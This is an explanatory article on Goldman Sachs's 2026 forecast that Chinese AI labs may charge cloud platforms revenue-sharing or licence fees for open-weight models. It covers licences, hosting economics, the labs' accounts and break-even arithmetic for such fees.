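# Goldman Sachs's forecast that Chinese AI labs may charge cloud platforms for open-weight models

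## What is an open-weight model, and who is paid when a cloud hosts it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. Most of the leading Chinese AI companies release language models this way. For about a year and a half from January 2025, they mostly used licences that let other firms sell access to the models without paying the developer. In July 2026, Goldman Sachs analysts forecast that Chinese labs would gradually move to licences that keep the weights open but require commercial users, including cloud platforms, to share revenue with the lab. Whether that is plausible depends on what a cloud platform gets when it downloads a model and where the customer's money goes afterwards.

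### What a lab gives away

A language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a small amount of code. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing lab Zhipu released in June 2026, has about 753 billion weights. The download is 1.51 terabytes (Willison, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*, 2026), which is too large for most laptops to store, let alone run. The model card for a compressed version, *GLM-5.2-FP8*, lists data-centre servers with Nvidia or AMD chips as suitable hardware. The weights are free to download, but running them costs money, and most customers would rather pay someone else to do it.

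Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. A lab trains each version of a model once, but inference uses chips and electricity every time somebody asks a question. Sellers measure it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, according to *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026). The tokens a customer sends usually cost less than the tokens the model writes back.

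Labs and journalists often loosely call these models "open source". Open-source software comes with the code needed to rebuild it, and the equivalent for a model would include the training data, or at least a full account of it. For *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla compared sixteen notable open releases with the Open Source Initiative's definition and found that none included the account of the data that the definition requires. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), instead uses "open-weight" for any model whose weights people may freely download, use and modify. The missing data hardly matters to a hosting company, which needs the weights and permission to sell what they produce.

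A cloud's permission to host a model comes from the model's licence. MIT and Apache 2.0 are standard permissive software licences that allow commercial use, including paid hosting, without a licence fee. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which requires little more than keeping the original copyright notice on copies.

### Two routes for one payment

Suppose a software firm uses GLM-5.2 to review its code. In a month it sends the model 10 million tokens and gets 2 million back.

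It can buy directly from Zhipu through the lab's API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another). Zhipu charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The full $22.80 bill goes to Zhipu, the lab that trained the model. Zhipu has to supply the computers, so it keeps a good deal less than that after costs.

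The firm can instead use Bailian (Model Studio in English), the platform on which Alibaba Cloud, China's leading cloud provider, sells access to models. Alibaba can download the weights, load them onto its own machines and bill customers by the token, a business known as model as a service. Alibaba Cloud's *glm-5.2* page lists Model Studio, not Zhipu, as the inference provider. The price in Alibaba Cloud's *GLM-5.2* listing is 8 yuan per million input tokens and 28 yuan per million output tokens, so the same month of code review costs 136 yuan (roughly $20), all of which Alibaba keeps.

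Goldman's analysts used these two companies as their example. Bailian can host GLM-5.2 without paying Zhipu a fee, as 卜 reported in *高盛深度报告* ("Goldman's in-depth report"), an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn about the bank's 50-page study. The analysts inferred that worldwide use of GLM-5.2 would far exceed the use reflected in the tokens and revenue from Zhipu's own API. The licence Zhipu chose permits free hosting, and Alibaba pays for the chips and bears the risk that they sit idle. Zhipu's repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, links to the paid API at the top of the page and offers the free downloads further down.

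The two routes can look almost identical to the customer. Bailian also carries an earlier Zhipu model under the label ZHIPU/GLM-5, and Alibaba Cloud's *ZHIPU/GLM-5* (2026) page lists Zhipu as the inference provider. In that case Alibaba provides the storefront, and Zhipu presumably receives most of the money. Who earns from inference depends on whose computers run the model, and buyers can learn little about that from the website's name.

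### The labs and the hosts

Five Chinese developers recur in this story:

- Zhipu, also known as Z.ai and listed in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Its revenue in 2025 was just $106 million, by Gordon's account, although at times in mid-2026 investors valued it at more than $127 billion.
- DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, is an offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer.
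- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models.
- MiniMax makes both text and video models and earns 60 to 70 per cent of its revenue outside China, as 卜 reported.
- Alibaba's Qwen team belongs to the group's cloud business, which sets it apart from the other four. Alibaba is a lab and a host at once. It is also an investor in Zhipu and Moonshot, whose models it can sell.

The hosts are more varied. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba run large general-purpose clouds that offer Chinese models among many other products. Google Cloud's *GLM 5* page, for instance, gives 10 February 2026 as the release date of its hosted version of Zhipu's GLM-5 and lists the United States as the place of processing. Specialist inference companies such as Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI depend much more on open models. In *How big is the open model economy today?*, Lambert (2026) treats these startups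 as the best gauge of the open-model market, partly because he has not seen the big clouds break down usage by model type.

Routers sit between customers and hosts. The best known, OpenRouter, lets a developer use hundreds of models through one account and forwards each request to a company that runs the chosen model. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, OpenRouter adds no markup to the host's price and earns its money from a fee on prepaid credits. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026. By November 2026, OpenRouter's *Z.ai* page for GLM-5.2 listed 24 providers. Around ten offers matched Zhipu's own list price, and several cost less than half as much. Zhipu earns money from a request on OpenRouter only if the router sends it to Zhipu's servers.

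Open models typically have many sellers. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. They found that open-source entrants drove rapid growth in the number of inference providers, and that open models cost about 90 per cent less than closed ones of similar intelligence. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and decides who may offer it, so fewer companies sell it.

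### Why the labs chose permissive licences

Chinese labs' earlier licences were more restrictive. Meinhardt and colleagues recount that DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 came with limits on redistribution and large-scale commercial use, and that Alibaba restricted some versions of its Qwen 2.5 to research. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers, under the MIT licence. R1 came close enough to the best American systems that the chipmaker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value of any US company until then. Alibaba released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0 in April, and Zhipu released GLM-4.5 under the MIT licence in July. Even the search company Baidu, whose chief executive had prominently defended closed models, published weights in June.

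Part of the reason was competitive pressure, because once a strong model is free, a rival of similar quality finds it hard to charge for permission to use its own. Reputation mattered too, because publishing the weights lets outsiders test a little-known lab's claims. Researchers at these companies also described openness as a way to win credibility abroad and keep a community of developers building on their work. Goldman's analysts also cited that community's feedback, which speeds up the next version, and the freedom to run one model both inside and outside mainland China.

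That last advantage matters more to Chinese labs than to most others. A Western company that would never send its data to a server in Beijing may be willing to run a Chinese model in an American data centre. US export controls have also kept Chinese labs short of advanced chips, so without outside hosts they would probably have struggled to serve worldwide demand.

The Chinese government encouraged this, but seems to have been a secondary cause. Beijing has promoted open-source technology since at least its 2017 AI plan. It mostly supported open models by creating favourable conditions rather than subsidising them directly, and DeepSeek appears to have had little or no state help before its breakthrough.

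It is less clear how the labs expected to make money from free weights. They hoped that wide use would lead people to their paid products. This makes good sense for Alibaba, since a company that builds on Qwen may well rent computers from Alibaba Cloud. It is a much weaker plan for Zhipu or DeepSeek, which had no large cloud business, and in December 2025 Meinhardt and colleagues still considered the returns uncertain. Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 had already added one condition to the MIT licence: products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to credit the model. The licence for Kimi K3, released a year later, obliges some large hosts to share revenue, according to a South China Morning Post article that ИноСМИ translated as *Дар всему человечеству* (2026).

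### How widely people used the models by mid-July 2026

The strategy succeeded in spreading the models. Chinese developers accounted for 17.1 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main public library of AI models, between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 15.8 per cent for American developers. In September 2025 Qwen overtook Meta's Llama as the most downloaded family of language models there.

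Downloads are a poor measure of how much a model is used, so most accounts use OpenRouter's token counts. In mid-July 2026, the five models with the most weekly tokens on the service were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, namely Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, as Axios reported in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Gordon counted six Chinese models in the top ten. Qwen was not among the six despite its many downloads, perhaps because many of the people who download it want its smaller versions, which they can run themselves.

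Estimates of the overall Chinese share vary a good deal. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*, citing CNBC, put it above 30 per cent in every week since 8 February and as high as 46 per cent, up from an average of 11 per cent the year before. Cheng (2026), in *China's cheap AI flood*, an analysis for the consultancy Sinolytics, found that Chinese models overtook American ones in February and had more than four times their token volume by late July. The two sets of figures can hardly describe the same traffic, because a fourfold lead with a 46 per cent share would leave American models with less than 12 per cent, and developers in other countries could not plausibly account for the rest. The most likely explanation is that one set covers all traffic and the other only the top-ranked models. Either way, the Chinese share rose steeply within a year.

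OpenRouter is also an unusual market. Its customers are developers who can switch models by changing a line of code, so low prices attract them quickly, and its figures exclude whatever people buy directly from a lab or a large cloud. The change was much smaller among ordinary American businesses, where OpenAI and Anthropic still dominated. The payments company Ramp found that 6.1 per cent of its corporate customers buying any AI paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5 per cent in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

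Some well-known companies had still adopted Chinese models. The crypto exchange Coinbase halved its AI spending by steering employees towards Kimi and GLM, according to its chief executive, and the coding startup Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi. When members of Congress asked Airbnb about its use of Chinese models, the company said it used only a few, all open-source, and ran them through approved service providers based in the United States. Under that arrangement, the customer pays the American host for inference, and the host owes the Chinese lab nothing if the model's licence is permissive.

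## What exactly did Goldman Sachs forecast?

Goldman Sachs made two statements in July 2026. In a research report that reached the press on 10 July, its analysts predicted that more Chinese labs would ask commercial users of their open models for a share of revenue. Later that month, the bank told the South China Morning Post that labs could start charging cloud platforms a licensing fee, an idea it called "paid weights". The report contains the fuller argument, and it is better evidence of what Goldman foresaw because it came out more than two weeks before Moonshot attached such a condition to Kimi K3.

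### The research report

Ronald Keung, Goldman's head of research on Asian internet companies, led the team that wrote the report, an investor guide to China's AI model companies. Its main theme was that Chinese models had begun to compete on quality as well as price. The analysts called this a move from the "DeepSeek moment" to the "Zhipu moment" (quoted in Semafor's *Zhipu AI bucks Hong Kong tech rout*, 2026). They also asked how labs could earn money from models they give away. *Stor analyse fra Goldman* (Langer, 2026), an article in a Danish business weekly, reproduces long extracts from the report in English.

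The analysts used "open source" and "open weight" in an unusual way. They called a model "open source" if its licence, like the MIT licence of GLM-5.2, lets anyone use it for free. They called it "open weight" if it came with a community licence, which is a lab's own licence that requires only large commercial users to make an agreement with the lab. Both kinds are open-weight by the usual definition, so the shift Goldman forecast from the first to the second would change who pays but keep the weights public.

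The forecast appears twice in Langer's extracts, and the analysts were more confident in one than in the other. In a list of things to watch in the second half of 2026, they wrote that there "may be a potential shift" to charging cloud platforms for the best-performing models. In their discussion of how labs make money, they called it the "likely next path" for the industry's other open models, but gave no date except "down the road". Neither passage gives a percentage, names the lab that would move next or estimates what the fees would bring in.

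The analysts pointed out that MiniMax's licence for its M-series models already required commercial users to reach terms with the company. They predicted that other labs would follow.

Goldman's analysts began with the fact that cloud platforms can host GLM-5.2 without paying Zhipu, its developer. Zhipu was targeting $1 billion in annual recurring revenue (current subscription and usage income, scaled up to a year) for the end of 2026. That figure excludes use through Bailian and similar hosts, and Goldman expected total use to be several times what passed through Zhipu's own API. The analysts added that companies that retrain a Chinese model and sell it under another name, as Cursor did with Composer 2, do not necessarily pay its developer either. The inference about total use is reasonable, given how many companies host GLM-5.2, but "several times" was a judgement, and the extracts include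 no measurement to support it.

A revenue share would let the lab earn money from that outside use without buying chips. In 卜's account of the report, Goldman expected agreements with platforms such as Bailian and Amazon's Bedrock to improve the labs' finances considerably for that reason. Goldman put the gross margin on the leading Chinese models at 10 to 20 per cent when the labs run them themselves. The analysts thought gross profit from inference would eventually have to cover the cost of training. A lab that lets others host its model for free has to recover that cost from the use that reaches its own servers.

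Goldman's nearer-term forecast covered only the best models. The analysts saw the Chinese market splitting in two. Leading models such as GLM-5.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max sold for about $1 per million tokens, averaged across input and output, while the cheap models for high-volume automated work sold for $0.06 to $0.20 and were in a price war. It makes sense that the forecast left out the cheap models, because a host has little reason to pay for one when several free models would do the same job.

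The labs could also raise money by keeping their best models closed. Alibaba had done this with its largest Qwen-Max models, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has never released the weights of its main Seed models. Goldman did not expect the other labs to close their best models for commercial reasons, although it noted press reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to the most advanced models. The risks it listed were mostly political, such as Western limits on Chinese models and on the supply of chips. It also listed competition from smaller models and new designs. Langer's extracts do not include the risk that hosts would refuse to pay, which is surprising because the forecast depends on their agreement.

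### What the market forecast implies

In the report, Goldman also forecast that the Chinese model industry's total revenue from API use and subscriptions would rise from 35 billion yuan in 2026 to 879 billion yuan in 2030, and that daily use would rise from 350 trillion tokens to 4,600 trillion.

Goldman's forecasts imply average revenue of 0.27 yuan per million tokens in 2026 and 0.52 yuan in 2030. The 2026 figure is revenue of 35 billion yuan divided by about 128 quadrillion tokens, which is the year's total if the daily figure holds for all 365 days. The 2030 figure comes from the same calculation.

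| | 2026 | 2030 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from API use and subscriptions | 35 billion yuan | 879 billion yuan | 25-fold |
| Tokens per day | 350 trillion | 4,600 trillion | 13-fold |
| Implied revenue per million tokens | 0.27 yuan | 0.52 yuan | 1.9-fold |

If Goldman's daily figures are year-end figures rather than averages for the year, the true totals are lower and both prices are somewhat higher.

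Several accounts get the growth in tokens wrong. 卜 puts it at about 25-fold, and so does 莊 in *美國AI公司危險了？*, a summary for the Taiwanese financial site Anue. The mistake may have started with Goldman, because Langer's extracts also mention 25-fold token growth. In the published figures, tokens grow 13-fold, from 350 to 4,600, and only revenue grows 25-fold. The average price therefore nearly doubles, whereas it would stay the same if tokens also grew 25-fold.

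That is a bold assumption for an industry in a price war, and Goldman expected prices for the cheaper models to stay under pressure through the second half of 2026. But the starting average is low, at 0.27 yuan, or about 4 US cents. This is less than the cheapest list prices in the report, presumably because the count includes many tokens that nobody pays for, such as those used by free chatbot users. Average income could therefore double without any increase in list prices if more of the use came from paying customers, programmers or businesses abroad. Goldman expected businesses abroad to pay more than customers in China.

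Hosting fees could also raise the average, but the forecast can't be used to estimate by how much. Goldman described the 879 billion yuan total as API and subscription revenue, and a licensing fee from a cloud platform is neither. The industry could therefore reach that total without any lab collecting a fee from a host. The total also appears to include closed models. Goldman estimated that ByteDance alone accounted for about 70 per cent of the tokens used in China, and open models for roughly 30 per cent.

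The token figures are also hard to reconcile with another Goldman forecast. The bank's US research team put worldwide use at 170 trillion tokens a day in 2026 and 4 quadrillion in 2030. Keung's team estimated higher use for Chinese models alone in both years. The two teams must have counted different things, and the US estimate may have left out China. Whatever the reason, the 2030 figures are best treated as rough indications of scale.

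### The "paid weights" remark

*China’s free AI models may not stay free, Goldman says*, a 28 July article in The Next Web, reports Goldman's second statement, citing the South China Morning Post. It attributes the statement to the bank without naming an analyst and quotes only the words "paid weights" from it.

The later remark is close in substance to the July report, but it was specifically about cloud platforms, while the report referred to commercial users in general. The Next Web named Moonshot and Zhipu as the labs that might charge, whereas the report had used MiniMax as its example. The Next Web also described the payment as a licensing fee, which, unlike a revenue share, could be fixed regardless of a host's sales. Nothing suggests that Goldman had changed its mind about which was more likely.

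Moonshot launched Kimi K3 between the two statements. The Standard's *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment* (2026) gives the model's average price as $2.30 per million tokens, a record for a Chinese model and well over twice GLM-5.2's $0.90. Goldman noted that shares in Zhipu and MiniMax had fallen sharply after the launch, and attributed the fall to investors' doubts about prices and about how long any Chinese lab could stay ahead. A fee set as a percentage of a host's sales also brings in more when the model's price is higher, so K3 was a better candidate for a hosting fee than any model on sale when Keung's team wrote its report.

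The Next Web's caution that no Chinese lab had announced such a fee was already out of date. Moonshot had released K3's weights on 27 July under a licence that obliges any company that sells access to the model and has annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot. Graham and Xu, in *Kimi’s Tightrope*, published that day, judged that almost every cloud platform that resells models was above the threshold. MiniMax's terms were older, and Goldman had described them in its report. Moonshot also had at least one revenue-sharing agreement, with the Chinese IT services company Chinasoft, which disclosed it in a regulatory filing in July, according to a Reuters story in The Indian Express, *Alibaba plans to charge big users of its next open-source AI model*.

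The Next Web's statement is true only in the narrow sense that Moonshot had announced an obligation to negotiate but had not published a price. The article also wrongly said that anyone could host K3 for free, though that was true of GLM-5.2.

The credit the second statement deserves as a forecast depends on when Goldman spoke to the newspaper. If it spoke before 27 July, it anticipated Moonshot's licence by a few days at most, and if it spoke afterwards, it was describing something that had already happened. The 10 July report came before the licence.

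### Goldman's stake in the labs

Goldman rates the two listed labs that would benefit most directly from hosting fees. In its July report, it began covering Zhipu with a Neutral rating and a target valuation of $110 billion, as 卜 reported, and repeated its Buy rating on MiniMax with a target price of HK$860 a share. Bank of America and Citi also recommended buying MiniMax but set much lower targets of HK$500 and HK$533, according to 每日经济新闻's *高盛、美银、花旗：给予MiniMax“买入”评级* (2026). Citi's target was 53.8 per cent above the share price, which implies a price of about HK$347, so Goldman expected the shares to more than double.

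Hosting fees do not seem to have been the main reason for that optimism. Goldman argued that MiniMax's models were cheap to run and its shares were cheap at 13 times the recurring revenue the bank expected by the end of the year. When it repeated the target on 25 July, it emphasised MiniMax's work across text, images and video, according to 中金在线's *高盛：MiniMax-W(00100)模型追求极致性价比 重申“买入”评级 目标价860港元* (2026). It kept the Buy rating in September, citing rising recurring revenue and improving margins.

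MiniMax shares stood at HK$245 at midday on 12 October, less than a third of Goldman's July target, according to etnet 經濟通's *AI大模型概念股｜傳OpenAI估值升至1.4萬億美元，智譜MiniMax曾彈逾半成可否追入？* (2026). Zhipu had dropped from more than HK$2,000 to HK$626. Share prices fall for many reasons, so these declines are weak evidence about licences, but they show that the market had become much less confident about the labs' prospects than Goldman was in July.

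The bank's connection with Moonshot is more direct. Moonshot had discussed a Hong Kong share listing with Goldman by 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *Moonshot AI plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In early September, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Goldman was one of the banks working on the listing, alongside China International Capital Corporation and Deutsche Bank. The Business Times ran the story as *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO, sources say*. Goldman declined to comment. By October, Bloomberg's sources were calling Goldman a sponsor of the listing and expected it in the first quarter of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. In Hong Kong, a company pays a sponsor to check its affairs and guide its listing application. Moonshot was considering raising as much as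 $5 billion.

Goldman therefore stood to earn money from selling shares in a company whose value partly depends on whether investors believe clouds will pay for its models. This interest is especially relevant to the "paid weights" remark, which came after the first reports of the listing talks, but it is not evidence that the forecast was insincere. Banks are supposed to keep their analysts separate from the staff who arrange listings, and the July report ranked Zhipu and DeepSeek, not Moonshot, as the strongest Chinese developers of text models.

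Not all of Goldman's analysts shared Keung's enthusiasm. In May, Sheridan, a co-head of the bank's technology research, had predicted that large American companies would beat China's low-cost open models because heavy spending on infrastructure would make the companies' own tokens cheaper. Asia Business Daily reported the remarks in *Chinese AI Models Cannot Defeat U.S. Big Tech"...Goldman Sachs Forecast*, and Sheridan also made them to the South China Morning Post. If Sheridan is right, Chinese labs will find it harder to charge hosts, since a fee would raise the price of models that people choose largely because they are cheap.

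### What Keung's team said afterwards

Keung updated the industry forecast on 3 August, a week after Moonshot published its licence. According to 陳 (2026), in *五年內增至1250億美元！高盛上修中國模型收入預期*, the team now expected Chinese model companies to reach a combined $13 billion in annual recurring revenue in 2026, up from an earlier estimate of $10 billion, and $125 billion in 2030. The update also repeated the July forecast of 35 billion yuan (about $5 billion) in revenue for 2026. The recurring figure is much higher, probably because it projects the latest income over a full year, while ordinary revenue includes earlier months when income was lower. The 2030 figure is roughly equal to the earlier forecast of 879 billion yuan, so Goldman seems to have raised its near-term estimate and left its 2030 estimate unchanged.

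The increase came mainly from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. An automated programming job used 4.17 million tokens on average, compared with 3,390 for an ordinary question and answer. 陳 does not mention licence income as a factor. Goldman still expected the industry to lose money in 2026, when training and inference would cost $11 billion, and to make an operating profit of $23 billion in 2030.

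Keung spoke about the industry again at Goldman's Asia Leaders Conference, which brought more than 1,400 investors to Hong Kong from 31 August to 2 September. Wallstreet-online's account, *Fortschritte in der Chipbranche verschärfen den Wettbewerb zwischen Chinas KI-Modellen* (2026), taken from Goldman's own magazine, covers competition between models, not licences. Keung said that the gaps between leading models were narrowing in many cases, especially in programming, and that investors were asking how a developer could stand out other than through performance. Developers might do so through lower costs and the "harness", the software around a model that gives it access to data and lets it follow a workflow. Chinese labs had only begun to invest in harnesses.

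These remarks fit poorly with the July forecast. The more similar the models are, the more easily a host can replace one that carries a fee with one that does not. And a lab that sells a popular harness can earn money directly from users, so it has less need to charge hosts.

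## Why would a lab want a hosting fee, and how much could it earn?

Chinese labs sell access to their models at low margins and spend several times their gross profit on developing the next ones. A hosting fee would increase their gross profit without adding much to their chip costs. The increase would depend on hosts' sales, the share of those sales the lab receives, and the lab's own margin.

### The labs' accounts

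Zhipu and MiniMax publish accounts because both are listed in Hong Kong. The table gives their results for the first half of 2026, with Zhipu's figures converted at 6.72 yuan to the dollar.

| January to June 2026 | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $142 million | $117 million |
| Cost of sales | $104 million | $96 million |
| Gross margin | 26.4% | 17.9% |
| Research and development | $317 million | $297 million |
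| Adjusted net loss | $292 million | $293 million |

The adjusted loss excludes shares awarded to staff and changes in the book value of financial instruments. By that measure, both companies' losses grew from a year earlier, although Zhipu's revenue rose fivefold and MiniMax's nearly fourfold. Revenue also fell short of analysts' forecasts, by about 30 per cent at Zhipu, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国AI企业智谱上半年营收逊于预期 亏损局面仍在持续* (2026), and by about 20 per cent at MiniMax, based on the forecast in wallstreet-online's *MiniMax vervierfacht Umsatz*.

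In these accounts, spending on chips that answer customers' requests is part of the cost of sales, and spending on chips that train new models is part of research and development. Zhipu's cost of sales rose more than sevenfold in a year, mainly because it bought more computing services, as AIX财经's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) explains. MiniMax (2026) attributed most of the increase in its research and development spending to cloud services for training. Zhipu's gross profit of about $38 million covered roughly an eighth of its research and development spending, and MiniMax's $21 million covered a fourteenth.

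The accounts stop in June, and sales have grown a great deal since. Zhipu put its annual recurring revenue at $1.6 billion in August, calculated by multiplying that month's revenue by twelve. It therefore took in about $133 million in August, almost as much as in the first half of the year. MiniMax reported more than $800 million in annual recurring revenue, but 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* cautions that labs use the term loosely. It can mean steady subscription income or all recent income scaled up to a year, and a good month for pay-as-you-go sales may not be repeated.

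Moonshot is still private, so its figures come from press reports. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in early March and reached $200 million in April and $300 million in June. It topped $1 billion in August, after the release of Kimi K3, and the company expected $2 billion by the end of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *China AI Star Moonshot Eyes $2 Billion Annualized Sales In 2026*. In mid-November, wallstreet-online's *50 Milliarden* still gave the August figure and the same target. Most of the growth seems to have come from subscriptions and from models Moonshot runs itself. NDTV Profit mentions fees from cloud platforms only as a possible source of further sales.

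So far the labs have covered their losses by selling shares. Zhipu had spent more than 93 per cent of the proceeds of its January listing by the end of June, and in July it made a well-timed sale of another HK$31.4 billion of shares. Its share price had peaked at HK$2,980 in June. The price fell 28 per cent on the day Moonshot launched K3 and another 20 per cent on the next trading day, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026).

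The Straits Times reported in *China's next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* that by late November the shares were more than 85 per cent below the peak, and MiniMax had dropped below its issue price. A lab whose shares have lost most of their value must give up a larger part of the company to raise the same money. Income that needs no new capital, such as a hosting fee, therefore becomes more attractive.

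### Too few chips for the customers

Moonshot launched K3 on Friday 17 July and stopped accepting new subscribers that Sunday. Requests over the previous 48 hours had far exceeded its forecasts and nearly reached the limit of what its computers could handle, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI pauses Kimi subscriptions amid surging demand, IPO push*. The company reserved its remaining capacity for people who were already paying.

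K3 is unusually expensive to run. It has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly four times as many as GLM-5.2, and people use it largely for programming and other long tasks in which software calls the model repeatedly. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that serving it to millions of people would probably cost Moonshot billions of dollars in chips and energy. Moonshot did not release the weights until 27 July, so for the first ten days other companies could not host K3 to take on the excess demand.

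Zhipu also acknowledged that shortages at busy times had affected its service, and it was exploring revenue-sharing agreements with global cloud providers, according to Ekonomim's *Çinli yapay zekâ şirketi Z.ai’nin geliri yüzde 400 arttı*. US export controls make such shortages hard to fix.

A lab that is short of computing capacity turns customers away. With a revenue share, it still earns something when a cloud platform serves them on the platform's own chips. This is the strongest commercial argument for the fee, but it weakens as the lab adds capacity. Moonshot's recurring revenue more than tripled between June and August, so it must have added a good deal of capacity.

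### What the fee is worth to the lab

If hosts sell $100 million of access to a lab's model in a year and pay the lab 30 per cent, the lab receives $30 million. That percentage is the most that Moonshot was seeking from the large American clouds, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The lab has some costs, such as engineers who help hosts set up the model and accountants who check the sales figures, but it pays nothing for inference.

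The lab would need much higher sales to make the same $30 million gross profit from its own API. At a gross margin of 15 per cent, the middle of Goldman's range of 10 to 20 per cent, it would need $200 million of sales and would spend $170 million on running the model. At 10 per cent it would need $300 million of sales, and at 20 per cent $150 million.

Some customers who buy from a host would otherwise have bought from the lab. In the worst case, every hosted sale replaces one of the lab's own at the same price. For each $100 of these sales, the lab loses $15 in gross profit but receives $30 from the host, leaving it $15 better off. More generally, the lab is no worse off as long as the host pays it a share of the sale at least as large as the lab's own gross margin.

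In practice only some hosted sales replace the lab's own. Let *s* be the lab's share of the host's sales, *m* the lab's margin on its own API and *d* the fraction of hosted sales that the lab would otherwise have made. Per dollar of hosted sales the lab gains *s* and loses *d* × *m*, so it is no worse off if

*s* ≥ *d* × *m*.

If the lab's gross margin is 15 per cent and half of the host's sales would otherwise have gone to the lab, a 7.5 per cent share of the host's revenue is enough to offset the lab's lost gross profit. Under a permissive licence the lab receives no share (*s* is zero), so it loses the gross profit on every sale that a host takes from it.

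The rule assumes that the host charges the same price as the lab. Several hosts sell GLM-5.2 for less than half of Zhipu's price. At half price, a 30 per cent fee is only 15 per cent of the lab's price, so a lab with a 15 per cent margin just breaks even on a sale it loses to the host.

Goldman's margin range is an average that includes the cost of all the chips involved, but a lab's actual loss when a customer leaves also depends on whether it has spare chips. A lab with idle chips it has already paid for saves very little when a customer leaves, so it loses nearly the whole price of the sale. A lab whose chips are fully booked, as Moonshot's were in July, can give the capacity to the next customer in the queue and loses almost nothing. The fee therefore suits a lab best when it is short of chips.

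Margins may not stay this low. Zhipu's API had a gross margin of 24.6 per cent in the first half of 2026, up from slightly below zero a year earlier and already above Goldman's range. The company also said that by late August its cost per token had fallen 80 per cent since the start of the year, while its average price had roughly doubled. If both changes applied to the same tokens, a business that broke even in January would have had a margin of about 90 per cent by August. That is hard to believe, and the two figures probably cover different mixes of models and customers. But Zhipu's margin may well have risen further over the summer.

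American labs probably have much higher gross margins. MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East* recounts that Brad Gerstner, whose firm owns stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, had heard rumours of margins of 50 to 60 per cent. A Chinese lab with margins like those would gain from a 30 per cent share of hosted sales only if no more than 50 to 60 per cent of those sales replaced its own.

### What the host can afford

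A host that pays the lab 30 per cent of its sales has 70 per cent left for chips, electricity, staff and profit. It makes a gross profit only if running the model costs less than 70 per cent of the price it charges.

This condition is hard to meet at Goldman's margins. If the lab keeps 15 per cent of the price, it spends the other 85 per cent on running the model. A host with the same costs and the same price would lose $15 on every $100 of sales after paying the fee. To break even, it would have to run the model for about 18 per cent less than the lab does, or charge about 21 per cent more.

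The lab wants a share of at least *d* × *m*, and the host can't pay more than its margin before the fee, so any deal has to fall between the two. If the lab and the host have the same costs and prices, and every hosted sale displaces one of the lab's, the only share that satisfies both is their common margin. The range is wider if the host brings in new customers or runs the model more cheaply.

Large clouds may have lower costs than the labs. Zhipu's board secretary told analysts on a call that the company gets its computing partly from its own machines and partly by renting capacity and buying services, as reported by 吕 (2026) in *期内亏损收窄 智谱强调收入构成转变并回应算力储备与行业竞争*. The rent includes the owner's profit, which a cloud with its own chips does not have to pay. American clouds can also buy advanced Nvidia chips that Chinese labs struggle to get. A specialist inference company that rents its chips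 has less of an advantage.

A cloud might also host a popular model at little or no profit, or even at a loss, to keep customers who also buy storage, databases and security. China Newsweek's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) makes this argument, but Guo Tao, an investor it interviewed, doubted that the largest clouds would agree to the full 30 per cent because they had so many other models to sell.

Guo also pointed out that "30 per cent of revenue" can mean different things. Suppose a customer spends $100 on K3 and the host spends $60 on chips and bandwidth. A 30 per cent share of the full price is $30. If the host deducts its costs first, the lab gets 30 per cent of the remaining $40, which is $12. If those costs were $85 instead, the lab's share after the deduction would be $4.50.

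The second method protects the host, because the fee can never turn a profit into a loss. Under this method, a lab with the same margin as the host gains only if fewer than 30 per cent of hosted sales displace its own, whatever that margin is. The choice of method could easily matter more than whether the headline share is 20 or 30 per cent.

### How prices change the fee

Because the fee is a percentage, it falls whenever the price does. Moonshot charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. K3.1 Pro, the successor it launched in October, costs $2 and $10, or $4 and $20 for a faster version, according to Exame (2026).

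The table shows the monthly bill, at each lab's own prices, for the software firm that sends a model 10 million tokens a month and gets 2 million back. It also shows what a 30 per cent fee would come to if a host charged the same prices. GLM-5.2 is included only for comparison, because its licence doesn't require hosts to pay Zhipu.

| | Customer's bill | 30% fee | Left for the host |
|---|---|---|---|
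| GLM-5.2 | $22.80 | $6.84 | $15.96 |
| K3.1 Pro | $40 | $12 | $28 |
| K3 | $60 | $18 | $42 |
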